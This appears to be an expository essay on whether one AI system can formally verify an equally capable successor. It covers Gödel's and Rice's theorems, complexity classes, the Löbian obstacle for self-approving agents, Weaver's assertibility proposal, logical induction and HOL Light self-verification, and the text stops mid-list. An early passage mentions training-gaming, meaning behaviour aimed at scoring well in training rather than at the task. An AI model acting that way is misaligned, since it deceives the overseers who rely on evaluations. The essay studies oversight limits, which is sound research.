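# Logical and computational limits on one AI system verifying another of equal power

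## The question and the two kinds of limit

Verifying a computer system means establishing that it has a property its users rely on, such as computing correct answers or never sending a password to a stranger. In the 1930s logicians proved that no method of proof or calculation can settle every question of this kind. Later work on computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems require, found that many checks that are possible in principle take too much of either to carry out. Both findings now matter for artificial intelligence. AI systems produce more code, text and reasoning than people can read, so developers have begun to use one system to check another, and the checker will not always be the stronger of the two.

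Suppose a company runs an AI system, A, and has just trained a successor, B, which does about as well as A at everything the company measures. The company gives A the program that runs B, the billions of numerical weights produced by B's training, and the logs of B's tests, and asks A to certify that B is safe to deploy. A can study this material for as long as the company is willing to pay. What could A then guarantee about B?

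A weaker form of this already happens. When Anthropic, an AI company, prepared the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (the safety report that accompanies a new model), it gave a near-final draft of the alignment section to another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview. That section covers whether the model has hidden or undesirable aims. The reviewer also had access to many of the internal chat channels where staff had discussed the findings. Its review called the draft "broadly accurate and candid" and reported no false statements, but noted that no evaluation specifically tested for training-gaming, which is behaviour aimed at a good score in training and not at the purpose of the task. Unlike in the case of A and B, the reviewer was the more capable model, and it compared a document with other documents instead of examining Opus 4.8 itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes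 another review by Claude. Models of nearly equal capability are also easy to find now. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, that model matches or exceeds Claude Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations.

Two kinds of limit might stop A. A logical limit holds no matter how much computing time A has. A computational limit arises when a program could compute the answer, but not within the time or memory available. The two have different causes and remedies, and which of them A runs into depends a good deal on what the company meant by "certify".

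### Four meanings of "verify"

The company's request has at least four readings:

- A proves a whole theory sound. A theory, in the logician's sense, is a set of axioms with rules of proof, whose proofs a machine can check. If B acts on whatever it can prove from certain axioms, A might try to show that those axioms never lead to a false conclusion.
- A decides a property of every possible program. Here the company wants a general-purpose gate: feed it any program at all, B included, and it answers "safe" or "unsafe" and is always right.
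- A decides a property of one given program, namely B as it stands.
- A checks one claim with the claimant's help. B, or B's developer, asserts something specific and supplies evidence, and A examines the evidence without trusting its source. Computer scientists call the two parties the prover and the verifier.

Writers on AI safety often mix logical and computational limits. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, lists Gödel's incompleteness theorem, Rice's theorem, exponentially long proofs and hardware failures together as obstacles, and concludes that fully accurate verification is impossible even in theory. The two theorems are logical limits, the length of proofs is a computational one, and hardware failures are neither. His main argument is a separate one, that every verifier might contain a mistake and so needs a verifier of its own, which needs another, and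 the chain never reaches certainty. That seems right, but it applies equally to an accountant checking a column of figures, and it doesn't depend on whether the verifier and the system it checks are equally powerful.

### Proving a theory sound

A theory is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931, in his second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent theory that includes a modest amount of arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The theorem applies to Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and to ZFC, the set theory in which mathematicians can formalise most of their subject.

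The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* explains why. For any such theory T, Gödel showed how to build a sentence G that T proves equivalent to "T does not prove G". If T proved G, it would also prove "T proves G", because a finite proof can be checked line by line within T. But T would then also prove "T does not prove G", by the equivalence, and so would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore does not prove G. This argument is elementary enough to carry out inside T, so T proves "if T is consistent, then T does not prove G". If T also proved its own consistency, it would prove "T does not prove G", and therefore G. Only an inconsistent theory proves G, so a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency.

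T also cannot prove its own soundness, because its consistency would follow. Soundness is the stronger property, since a consistent theory can still prove something false. For example, assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and consider the theory formed by adding the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". By the theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot refute this axiom, so the enlarged theory is consistent even though it proves a falsehood.

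A theory's inability to prove its own consistency is in one way a smaller loss than it sounds, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the sentence that it is consistent. Such a proof would therefore carry no weight. Yampolskiy makes a parallel point about software, that a program that verifies itself may contain an error that makes it report that it is correct.

The consequence for other verifiers is more serious, because if ZFC cannot prove its own consistency, no weaker theory can prove it either. This defeated the mathematician David Hilbert's hope of using a weak, uncontroversial theory to secure stronger ones. Any proof that ZFC is consistent must assume something that ZFC does not prove. One can add the consistency of ZFC as a new axiom, and the larger theory then proves ZFC consistent in one line. But the larger theory cannot prove its own consistency without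 a further axiom, and the process repeats without end. Someone who doubted ZFC is unlikely to trust the larger theory more. Löb's theorem, which is related to Gödel's result, makes it difficult for an agent to approve a successor with the same axioms.

Two recent papers apply Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that any formal framework adequate for reasoning about a general AI system contains Peano arithmetic, and that some alignment properties must therefore be true of the system but unprovable in the framework. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) starts from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's version of the theorem, in which every checker has some truth it cannot prove, and applies it to AI systems that ought to answer acceptable prompts and block undesirable ones. In both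 papers, the theorem shows only that some unprovable truth exists. Peano arithmetic can still prove infinitely many facts about particular programs, such as that a certain sorting routine always returns its list in order. One can find out whether B's safety is provable only by examining B.

### Deciding a property of every program

In 1936 Alan Turing proved the halting theorem, which states that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever on that input. Suppose such a program, H, existed. We could then write a program D that reads the text of a program, uses H to check whether that program halts when run on its own text, and does the opposite. D loops for ever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "loops". When D runs on its own text, H's output about D is therefore wrong, so H cannot exist.

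In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to nearly everything a verifier might want to know. Rice's theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. "Never prints a certain eight-digit password" is one such property. No program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property, because a program that could do so could also decide halting. To find out whether some program P halts, one would write a new program that runs P with its output suppressed and prints the password if and only if P finishes, and then check whether the new program has the property.

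Questions of this kind are undecidable, meaning that no program, however large, answers them correctly on every input. This result applies only to checkers that must give a correct yes or no every time, not to those that may also answer "don't know". For example, a checker could approve only programs that contain no loops or other repetition. All such programs halt, so the checker would never approve one wrongly, though it would decline to approve many harmless programs.

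David Jilk, whom Yampolskiy quotes, states the limit carefully: there can be no general automated procedure for verifying that an agent absolutely conforms to any given set of rules. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* makes a stronger claim, about a single system. It derives from Rice's theorem that any non-trivial alignment property of "a Turing-complete AGI" is undecidable, where Turing-complete means able to run any program, given enough memory. This is true in one sense, because people can give such a system any program as input, so no verifier can correctly predict what the system will do for every input. But the paper also concludes that no verifier can certify safe behaviour over the whole range of inputs, and this does not follow from Rice's theorem for a single system. For example, a system that can run any program could have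 a filter that blocks every digit in its output. It could still carry out any computation, writing its numbers as words, and a short proof would show that it never prints an eight-digit password.

### Deciding a property of one program

Strictly speaking, a single yes-or-no question cannot be undecidable. If the question is whether B ever prints the password, either a program that always answers "yes" is correct or a program that always answers "no" is. The difficulty is finding out which one is correct, and neither Turing nor Rice proved that this is impossible.

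Incompleteness can limit what a verifier can prove about even a single program. One example is a program that checks every ZFC proof in turn and halts if it finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the program runs forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZFC cannot prove that it does. A verifier with a stronger theory, such as ZFC plus the assumption that ZFC is consistent, can prove it at once. The example is rather contrived because it is built from the theory's own consistency, and ordinary software may rarely have this problem. Still, Turing's theorem rules out a general test for which programs have it.

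Real machines differ from Turing's in another respect. His have unlimited memory. A program that has to manage with *m* bits of memory, and receives nothing from outside while it runs, can be in at most 2<sup>*m*</sup> different states. If it runs for more steps than that, it has returned to a state it was in before, and from there it will go round the same loop for ever. So one can decide whether it halts: run it for 2<sup>*m*</sup> steps and see. The logical limit has gone, and a bill has arrived in its place. (B with a network connection and room to store files elsewhere is not so confined, and for a system like that the unlimited-memory picture may be the better approximation.)

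### Checking a claim, and what it costs

Complexity theorists measure how hard a problem is by how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size of the input, *n*. Suppose a host has 100 acquaintances, some of whom have quarrelled with one another. To check a proposed guest list for enemies, the host compares the names two at a time, which takes at most *n*² comparisons, or 10,000 when *n* is 100. To find a good list by brute force, the host may have to try every possible list. Each acquaintance is either on the list or off it, so there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> lists, or about 1.27 × 10<sup>30</sup>. A machine that performs a billion steps a second can check one list in a hundredth of a millisecond, but would need about forty trillion years to go through all of them, even at one step per list. A program with only 100 bits of memory also has 2<sup>100</sup> possible states.

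A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of *n*, up to a constant factor. Theorists treat polynomial time as the rough boundary of what is feasible. The boundary is rough because a method that takes *n*<sup>50</sup> steps also counts as polynomial, though it would be too slow to use.

The question "Can the host invite forty people with no quarrel among them?" is in the class NP, which consists of the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a verifier can check in polynomial time. Here the certificate is a list of forty suitable guests, which the host can verify by checking 780 pairs. Finding the list may have taken a great deal of work, but the host does not have to repeat it.

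The class coNP contains the reverse questions, for which every "no" has a short certificate. One example is "Does every list of forty contain a quarrel?", where a single list without a quarrel proves that the answer is "no". Nobody knows of a certificate for "yes" that is short in all cases, so the claimant may have little to offer beyond the full exhaustive search. Safety claims tend to have this form. One bad message disproves the claim "No message of up to 100 characters makes B print the password", but if the claim is true, the prover may have no short proof of it.

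PSPACE is wider still. It contains every question that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the program takes. Suppose the host and a rival take turns adding guests to the list, neither may add anyone who has quarrelled with somebody already on it, and the first who cannot add a name loses. One PSPACE question is whether the host, who goes first, can guarantee a win. A program can explore the possible games one by one while remembering only the current game, which takes at most 100 names and some bookkeeping. But the search may take very long, and the certificate can be far too long to read, because a winning strategy has to include a reply to everything the rival might do at every turn. In an interactive proof, the verifier avoids reading the strategy by questioning a much stronger prover.

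Every question that a program can answer in polynomial time lies in both NP and coNP, and both of those classes lie inside PSPACE. Most theorists believe that all three classes contain questions no polynomial-time program can answer, but nobody has proved this, even for PSPACE. Gödel's, Turing's and Rice's results are theorems, while many of the computational limits people cite against verification depend on well-supported conjectures that a fast enough algorithm could in principle disprove.

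These classes also describe the worst case, the hardest input of each size. For example, a host who wants forty guests with no quarrels between them needs no search if none of the host's acquaintances have ever quarrelled. Calling a problem intractable means that it is decidable but that its worst cases need, or probably need, infeasible resources. That rules out a fast method for all instances but doesn't determine how hard a particular instance is, much as Rice's theorem doesn't determine whether a particular program can be verified.

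Logical limits restrict this kind of checking less than the others. A machine can confirm that each line of a proof follows from the lines before it, and no incompleteness theorem prevents that. But if a claim is true and the axioms that the prover and verifier share do not imply it, the prover has no proof to send. Perhaps more often, a proof exists but is too long. Yampolskiy mentions a computer-generated proof that fills 200 terabytes, far more than any human could read.

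### Two senses of equal power

"Equal power" can mean equal proof strength or an equal computing budget. A and B have equal proof strength if they reason from the same axioms, so that each could eventually prove whatever the other can. They have equal computing budgets if they can use the same number of steps and the same amount of memory. Neither implies the other. A phone and a data centre that both reason from ZFC have the same proof strength but vastly different budgets. Two identical laptops have the same budget, but if one reasons from ZFC and the other from Peano arithmetic, their proof strengths differ, because ZFC can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent and Peano arithmetic cannot.

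Gödel's theorem applies when A and B have the same axioms. If both reason from ZFC, a faster computer doesn't help A prove those axioms consistent, but one additional axiom lets it do so immediately. Equal computing budgets create a different limit. A can repeat any single run of B, but doing so uses its whole budget, and the company wants to know about all the runs B might ever make. More computing time helps here, and a good certificate from B might too. New axioms mostly don't, although a stronger theory can make some proofs much shorter.

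The halting theorem and Rice's theorem do not require either kind of equality. The program D on which the checker H fails does hardly more work than H, and for any larger checker, the same construction produces a new D on which that checker fails.

Developers who report parity between their models are using a looser sense of equal power than either of these. Similar test scores reveal little about axioms, and a language model has no official list of axioms, so the notion of proof strength fits it awkwardly. Its computing budget can be measured, but two models with the same scores may use very different amounts of computation to reach them.

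## A successor that reasons in the same proof system

A language model has no official axioms, but an agent can be designed to have them, which raises the question of whether it could certify another agent with the same axioms. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this question in a 2013 manuscript from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Their agent acts only when it has proved, in a fixed theory T, that the act serves its goal. Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a similar design, the Gödel machine, in 2003. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes it as a program that may change any of its own code as soon as it has found a proof in favour of the change. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were looking for agents that "tile", meaning that each agent approves a successor of the same design, in an endless sequence.

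Suppose that A runs a greenhouse and its goal is to keep the temperature above 5 °C tonight. T contains arithmetic and a description of the greenhouse and its heaters. A is considering whether to switch on B, which will pick one heating schedule from a fixed list and run it. B follows the same rule as A, so it runs a schedule only after proving in T that the schedule will keep the greenhouse warm. Grant also that A can prove that B will run something. A's case for switching B on would then go like this:

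1. If A switches B on, B runs some schedule b.
2. B runs b only if T proves "if B runs b, the greenhouse stays warm".
3. So T proves "if B runs b, the greenhouse stays warm".
4. So if B runs b, the greenhouse stays warm.
5. So if A switches B on, the greenhouse stays warm.

To move from line 3 to line 4, A needs the reflection principle for T, which states that whatever T proves is true. Most people would overlook this assumption, since nobody would have given the agents T without believing its axioms, but A can use only what T proves. If □X stands for "T proves X", the principle consists of every sentence of the form □X → X. A needs only a few of these, one for each schedule on the list, but T doesn't prove even all of those.

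A could read B's proof once B finds it, but that would defeat the purpose if A is building B to find schedules that A has not thought of and run them without asking.

### Löb's theorem

The logician Leon Henkin once asked what could be said about a sentence that asserts its own provability. Martin Löb answered in 1955 with a more general theorem: if T proves □P → P, then T proves P. (Henkin's sentence is equivalent to its own provability, so T proves the required conditional, and therefore proves the sentence.) The theorem holds for any theory that includes enough arithmetic and has proofs that a machine can check. Its proof uses three facts about such theories:

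- Necessitation: if T proves X, then T proves □X, because T can verify the finished proof line by line.
- Distribution: T proves □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y), because a proof of X → Y and a proof of X join into a proof of Y.
- Introspection: T proves □X → □□X. This is necessitation again, carried out inside T.

It also uses a sentence L that amounts to "if I am provable, then P". Gödel's method for building self-referential sentences supplies one for any P. Now assume that T proves □P → P. T then proves each of the following lines:

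1. L ↔ (□L → P), by the construction of L.
2. □L → □(□L → P), from line 1 by necessitation and distribution.
3. □(□L → P) → (□□L → □P), by distribution.
4. □L → □□L, by introspection.
5. □L → □P, from lines 2, 3 and 4.
6. □P → P, by assumption.
7. □L → P, from lines 5 and 6.
8. L, from lines 1 and 7.
9. □L, from line 8 by necessitation.
10. P, from lines 7 and 9.

The key step is line 7, which states that if L is provable then P holds. L states the same thing, so a proof of line 7 also gives a proof of L.

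A consistent theory T proves □P → P only for those sentences P that it already proves. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows if we take P to be "0 = 1". The sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 expresses that T is consistent, so if T proves it, T also proves 0 = 1. If T proved the whole reflection principle, which is □P → P for every P, it would prove every sentence.

In the greenhouse example, A needs T to prove □X → X for every schedule b on the list, where X is "if B runs b, the greenhouse stays warm". By Löb's theorem, T proves □X → X only if it also proves X. B's rule about proofs therefore doesn't help, because A could approve B this way only if every schedule on the list provably kept the greenhouse warm, including the one that leaves the heaters off all night.

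The symbol □ means that a proof exists, whatever its length, and A may search for as long as it likes, so a faster computer doesn't help. (Andrew Critch proved a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, which applies once the limit is high enough, as *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) explains, though *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists the exact cost in extra length as an open problem.)

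### What the obstacle leaves open

The Löbian obstacle is therefore a narrow logical limit. An agent that acts only on proofs in a consistent theory T cannot give general approval to a successor that also reasons in T, based on the successor's rule alone. Giving the successor a stronger theory does not help, because a proof that the stronger theory is sound would also show that T is sound.

A can still approve single acts. Suppose B has no control over the heaters and only searches for proofs. If B reports that it has proved that schedule 7 works, A learns only that T proves it, and is stuck at line 3 again. If B sends the proof, A can check it and then has a proof of its own. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, finds it strange that A must carry out the full check even though it already knows the result. The proof might also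 be astronomically long, even where a short argument shows that it exists, so an agent that avoids the logical limit in this way may run into a computational one.

A can also use evidence about B if its designers let it act without a proof. For example, A could test B on a thousand simulated nights to estimate how often the temperature falls below 5 °C, and Löb's theorem does not apply to that estimate.

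Finally, A can approve a B that reasons in a weaker theory, provided that A's theory proves the weaker one sound.

### A chain of three

Let T<sub>0</sub> be Peano arithmetic plus the facts about the greenhouse. Let T<sub>1</sub> be T<sub>0</sub> plus the reflection principle for T<sub>0</sub>, and let T<sub>2</sub> be T<sub>1</sub> plus the reflection principle for T<sub>1</sub>. A reasons in T<sub>2</sub>, its successor B reasons in T<sub>1</sub>, and B's successor C reasons in T<sub>0</sub>.

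A can now get from line 3 to line 4, because B will run a schedule only if T<sub>1</sub> proves that it works, and T<sub>2</sub> has an axiom stating that if T<sub>1</sub> proves this, it is true. B can approve C in the same way, using the extra axioms of T<sub>1</sub>. But C has no extra axioms for approving another agent that uses T<sub>0</sub>, so it can approve only an agent that uses a weaker system.

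The loss of strength affects which programs an agent will run. One example is a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic and turns off the heaters if it finds one. B can prove that this program is harmless, because T<sub>1</sub> proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. C cannot prove this and would refuse to run the program. The designers could plan for a thousand generations by starting A at T<sub>999</sub>, but they have to choose the number in advance, and every successor will be able to prove less than the agent that built it. This is odd for a scheme of self-improvement, in which each generation is supposed to be better than the last.

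### Chains that keep their strength

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff recognized this problem and offered partial solutions. According to Weaver, their manuscript gives two constructions of an infinite sequence of agents in which each agent can prove that it is justified in activating the next, and no agent's deductive power falls below a level fixed at the start. He calls the constructions clever but says they have "a nonstandard flavor", which he thinks is probably unavoidable.

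Weaver's own proposal begins with the easier problem of the assistant that only proves theorems. The obvious repair is too narrow. It lets A act on a proof of □X whenever a proof of X would permit the act. This changes what A does without adding to what T proves, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. But A might prove "either X is true or T proves X" without being able to prove either half. A proof of the whole sentence would not permit the act, even though a proof of either half would.

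A similar problem arises with general statements. A might prove that T proves X(n) for every number n, but still be unable to prove "for every n, X(n)". No consistent theory of the relevant kind can always infer the second from the first. For example, let X(n) be "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T can show that it proves each of these sentences. If n encodes no such proof, a mechanical check confirms it. If n does encode one, T is inconsistent and proves everything. If T could then conclude "for every n, X(n)", it would have proved its own consistency.

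Weaver therefore adds a new predicate to the theory, "is assertible", meaning roughly that a sentence has a perfect rational justification. The theory allows the inference from X to "X is assertible", but has no general rule for the reverse. He also drops the law of excluded middle (that every sentence is either true or false) for sentences that contain the new predicate. Under these rules, the sentence "this sentence is not assertible" causes no contradiction. The enlarged theory proves that all its own theorems are assertible, which is a restricted statement of its own soundness. The agent's licence then gains a clause that if a proof of X permits an act, so does a proof that X is assertible. This clause lets A act on B's report that it has a proof, without seeing the proof, and it also works in the two harder cases.

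This works, but the trust comes from the people who wrote the licence. They let the agent act on assertible sentences, although the theory never proves that assertible sentences are true. Weaver shows that their confidence is justified if the original theory is sound, because then no false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. Consistency alone is not enough. If the original theory is Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", the enlarged theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Every sentence is then assertible, so the licence would let the agent do anything.

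Delegating action is harder, as Weaver says, because A has to affirm in advance any judgement B might make. His solution requires each agent to prove a different number of layers of assertibility. In a chain of three agents, A needs three layers, so it may act if it proves that the act makes it assertible that it is assertible that it is assertible that the goal is met. B needs two layers and C needs one. A's reasoning about B's proofs adds one layer, so an act that meets B's standard also meets A's. All three agents use the same theory, so none of them loses axioms.

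An endless chain would need an endless sequence of whole numbers that falls by one at each step, and no such sequence exists. Weaver replaces the numbers with symbols, κ<sub>1</sub>, κ<sub>2</sub>, κ<sub>3</sub> and so on, and adds an axiom for each, stating that it is one more than the next. No ordinary numbers satisfy all these axioms together, but they can satisfy any finite selection. Since any single proof uses only finitely many of the axioms, no contradiction follows. Weaver assumes without proof that his earlier theorems carry over to this setting. A also never establishes that the greenhouse will stay warm, only that this is assertible some unspecified number of times over, so it is hard to say what a company would learn from such a certificate.

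### Trust without certainty

Another way to weaken the demand is to ask for well-founded confidence instead of proof. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them each day as it finds more proofs. The probabilities act as market prices, and the defining condition is that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits against them while risking only a limited sum.

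Such a reasoner, called a logical inductor, learns to place limited trust in the theory it draws its proofs from. If the theory is consistent, the inductor comes to expect that no contradiction will turn up within any specified computable number of steps, according to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on the same work. The inductor also comes to trust its own later judgements. Instead of "if I prove X, then X", the paper considers the condition that a reasoner who learns it will later give X a probability above 95% should give X at least about 95% now.

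Taken literally, the condition fails. Let X be "my later probability for X will be below 95%". On learning that its later probability will be above 95%, a good reasoner concludes that X is false and drops its present probability to about zero. So the theorem gives the reasoner only a slightly blurred view of its later probabilities:

E<sub>now</sub>[1(X) × Ind(P<sub>later</sub>(X) > *p*)] ≳ *p* × E<sub>now</sub>[Ind(P<sub>later</sub>(X) > *p*)]

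Here E<sub>now</sub> is the reasoner's present expectation, and 1(X) equals 1 if X is true and 0 if it is false. Ind equals 0 when the reasoner's later probability for X is below *p*, and rises gradually to 1 over a narrow band just above *p*. The sign ≳ means "at least, up to an error that shrinks to zero as the days go by". If Ind jumped straight from 0 to 1 at *p*, the formula would mean that among the cases where the later self is more than *p* confident in X, the present self expects X to be true at least a fraction *p* of the time.

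This is stronger than expecting one's later beliefs to be right on average. A reasoner might give X a probability of one half and be sure that its later self will work out the answer and then believe the opposite. Its expected later probability is still one half, equal to its current one, but it doesn't trust its later self. The theorem rules out this kind of distrust in the long run.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor would still meet the definition if its probabilities were completely ruined on day 23, because the definition constrains only what happens eventually. It therefore gives no guarantee to a company that has to decide about B this week. The shorter paper acknowledges that the known convergence bounds are poor, that the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and that it does not make decisions. The theorem is also about one reasoner's confidence in its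 own later beliefs, whereas B may be a quite different program that acts. The theorem does show that self-trust as such is not paradoxical, and that the paradox comes from demanding certainty.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on when AI systems could improve themselves, similarly weakens the requirement. It treats full certification of a successor as impossible because of the obstacle, and requires only approximate trust over a limited period.

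### Changing the logic

One might avoid Löb's theorem by removing one of the assumptions its proof needs. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, does this for the logics that philosophers and game theorists use to describe knowledge and belief, where "the agent knows" or "the agent believes" replaces "T proves". He shows that the standard versions become inconsistent if the agent can consider sentences such as "if I believe this sentence, then P". He therefore drops the assumption of introspection, so an agent may believe something without believing that it believes it. His two logics differ in how much support a belief must have, and he shows that Löb's theorem cannot be derived in either.

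A proof-based agent cannot use this remedy, because its introspection follows from the fact that a machine can check proofs. An agent that gave up machine-checkable proofs could no longer recognise a proof.

Ahrenbach's logics also face what philosophers call the knower paradox. They keep the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, and the rule that an agent knows every theorem of the logic. Suppose the agent knows the sentence "I do not know this sentence". Then the sentence is true, so the agent does not know it, which contradicts the supposition. This proves that the agent doesn't know the sentence. But that is what the sentence says, so it is a theorem, and by the rule the agent knows it. The contradiction does not depend on introspection. Ahrenbach insists that a realistic agent must be able to consider self-referential sentences, but the models he uses to show his logics sound do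 not include any. His logic of belief may escape the paradox because it has no axiom that beliefs are true, but without that axiom A cannot get from line 3 to line 4.

### Whether trust needs the principle at all

Some critics think the whole difficulty comes from a bad definition of trust. A relies on T's proofs for everything it does, including running its own schedules, without first proving T sound. The critics argue that A should therefore be able to rely on B's use of T in the same way, and that a definition of trust under which an agent doesn't even trust itself must be faulty.

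They are right that A doesn't need the reflection principle to act. Once it has proved that a schedule works, it runs the schedule. One could even give A a rule that lets it conclude X whenever it has proved □X, and if T is sound, this rule will never lead A into error. But the rule applies only when A has proved □X for a particular X. In the argument about B, line 3 rests on the supposition that B will run some schedule b, and A doesn't yet know which. To get to line 4, A needs the conditional □X → X ("if T proves this, then it is true"), and Löb's theorem applies to that conditional however one defines trust.

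The designers could permit A to switch on any successor that follows A's own rule in T. This seems sensible if they are confident that T is sound, and Löb's theorem does not rule it out. But A's approval of B would then rest on the designers' confidence instead of a proof. A could also use this permission only for successors it can recognise as following the rule, so if B's code looks very different from A's, A would still have to prove that B runs nothing without a proof in T.

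## A proof assistant that certifies its own logic

Some programs in practical use, such as proof assistants, do have official axioms. A user writes a mathematical argument in a formal language, and the proof assistant checks every step. Mathematicians use proof assistants to check theorems, and engineers use them to prove that chips and software meet their specifications. Anyone who relies on such a proof also relies on the proof assistant, so its developers have a practical reason to ask whether it can certify itself.

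John Harrison's proof assistant HOL Light has one of the smallest kernels, at about 400 lines of code. It uses higher-order logic, so its statements can be about all functions and all sets of numbers as well as the numbers themselves. Only the kernel can create an object of the type "theorem", which it does by applying ten rules of inference to three axioms and the user's definitions. The rest of the system has to call the kernel for each step, so a mistake elsewhere can make a proof fail but cannot produce a false theorem.

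A mistake in the kernel can do far more damage, because if it lets someone derive a contradiction, they can then derive every sentence. The theorems the kernel accepted earlier may all be true, but its acceptance would no longer be a reason to believe any of them.

Such mistakes are easy to make. "There is a number y larger than x" is true whatever x is, so a prover should be able to replace x with any number. But if it replaces x with y without renaming the y already there, the result is "there is a number y larger than y", which is false. Past versions of HOL, the family of provers that includes HOL Light, contained bugs of this kind.

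### Harrison's two proofs

In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), Harrison set out to verify both the logic and the code that implements it, and he used HOL Light itself to do so. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, HOL Light cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Harrison therefore proved two neighbouring results:

- HOL Light proves that HOL Light without its axiom of infinity is consistent.
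- HOL Light with one additional axiom proves that the whole of HOL Light is consistent.

In both proofs, Harrison represented the formulas of HOL as data, defined which of them are provable, and built a universe of sets in which every formula has a truth value. He then showed that each inference rule leads from true premises to true conclusions. Every provable formula is therefore true in this universe. "False" is not true there, so it is not provable.

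The proofs differ in how large the universe has to be. HOL sorts its objects into types. The basic types are the two truth values and the "individuals", and for any two types there is also a type of functions from one to the other. Only the axiom of infinity requires infinitely many individuals. Without it, there can be just one individual. Every type is then finite, and all the types together fit inside one infinite set, which the full logic can provide.

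With the axiom, there are at least as many individuals as natural numbers. The universe must then also hold all sets of individuals, all sets of those sets, and so on, and each of these collections is larger than the last. HOL Light cannot prove that any one set is big enough for all of them. Harrison's extra axiom provides one, by stating that there is a size ι with

ℵ<sub>0</sub> < ι, and 2<sup>κ</sup> < ι whenever κ < ι.

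Here ℵ<sub>0</sub> is the size of the set of natural numbers, and 2<sup>κ</sup> is the number of subsets of a set of size κ. So ι is larger than any size one can reach by starting with the natural numbers and repeatedly taking the set of all subsets. ZFC proves that such a size exists, and few mathematicians would object to it. Still, in both results the certifying theory is stronger than the certified one, as in the chain of greenhouse agents.

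### Where the boundary lies

In *HOL in HOL*, Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026) identify where the certifying theory has to become stronger. They take the core logic that HOL Light shares with several other provers and represent it in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant with a very similar logic. Their first tier contains what plain Isabelle/HOL can prove about this core, and their second contains what it can prove only with a large universe of sets added.

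The logic without infinity is on the first tier. Its model has one individual and two truth values. This gives two functions from individuals to truth values, four from truth values to truth values, and sixteen from those four functions to truth values. The numbers grow quickly but stay finite. Benzmüller and Kirchner show that all fifteen rules of their calculus preserve truth in this model, so the calculus cannot derive a contradiction. Gödel's theorem does not rule out this proof, because a logic with such a model is too weak to contain arithmetic, or even to prove that there are two different individuals.

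This tier ends at the Dedekind axiom of infinity, which states that some function from individuals to individuals sends different individuals to different individuals but misses at least one. Adding one is such a function on the natural numbers, since it never produces 0. No such function exists on a finite set. If five people sit on five chairs, one to a chair, no chair is left over. The axiom is therefore false in every finite model, so finite models cannot show it to be consistent.

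Requiring infinitely many individuals does not by itself prevent certification. Plain Isabelle/HOL can certify the endless list of sentences "there are at least two individuals", "there are at least three individuals" and so on, which together require infinitely many individuals. A derivation of a contradiction would use only finitely many of these sentences, and a large enough finite model makes all of those true. The Dedekind axiom implies every sentence on the list, but the list does not imply the axiom, because a derivation of the axiom would also use only finitely many sentences, and some finite model makes those true and the axiom false.

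Constructing an infinite model by some other route in plain Isabelle/HOL runs into Harrison's problem that no single type is provably large enough. Henkin models are more economical, since their function types need not contain every function, but the usual way to build one for the Dedekind axiom starts by assuming that the axiom is consistent. Benzmüller and Kirchner argue that no other method can succeed if the logic also includes the axiom of choice, because the logic is then as strong as Isabelle/HOL's own core, and proving it consistent would amount to Isabelle/HOL proving its own consistency. They have not machine-checked this step, but they suggest Paulson (2021), *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle*, as a template for doing so, since it gives a full proof of the second incompleteness theorem in Isabelle/HOL.

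For the second tier, their proof needs only seven assumptions about a type in which some collections count as "small". Roughly, the assumptions are that one can form pairs, that small collections have codes, that parts and products of small collections are small, that the collection of all small parts of a small collection is small, and that at least one infinite collection is small. Every type in the resulting model lies within finitely many power-set steps of the natural numbers, so the model covers only a tiny part of the universe that ZFC describes. However, they construct only one example of a type that meets the assumptions, by adding all of ZFC to Isabelle/HOL, and they leave open whether all seven are necessary.

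A stronger assumption provides the reflection principle that A lacked in the greenhouse example. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) distinguish an inner HOL, represented as data, from the outer HOL in which they reason about it. They assume that outer HOL has a type about as large as a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a size of infinity that ZFC cannot prove to exist. In outer HOL, one can then infer X from "inner HOL proves X." An agent reasoning in outer HOL could use this to approve a successor reasoning in inner HOL, though the successor would again be weaker than the agent.

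### The logic and the code

A kernel can fail because its rules are inconsistent or because its code does not follow them. Harrison treats these as separate tasks, and Gödel's theorem limits only one of them. Compare two claims about HOL Light's kernel:

- It never accepts "0 = 1".
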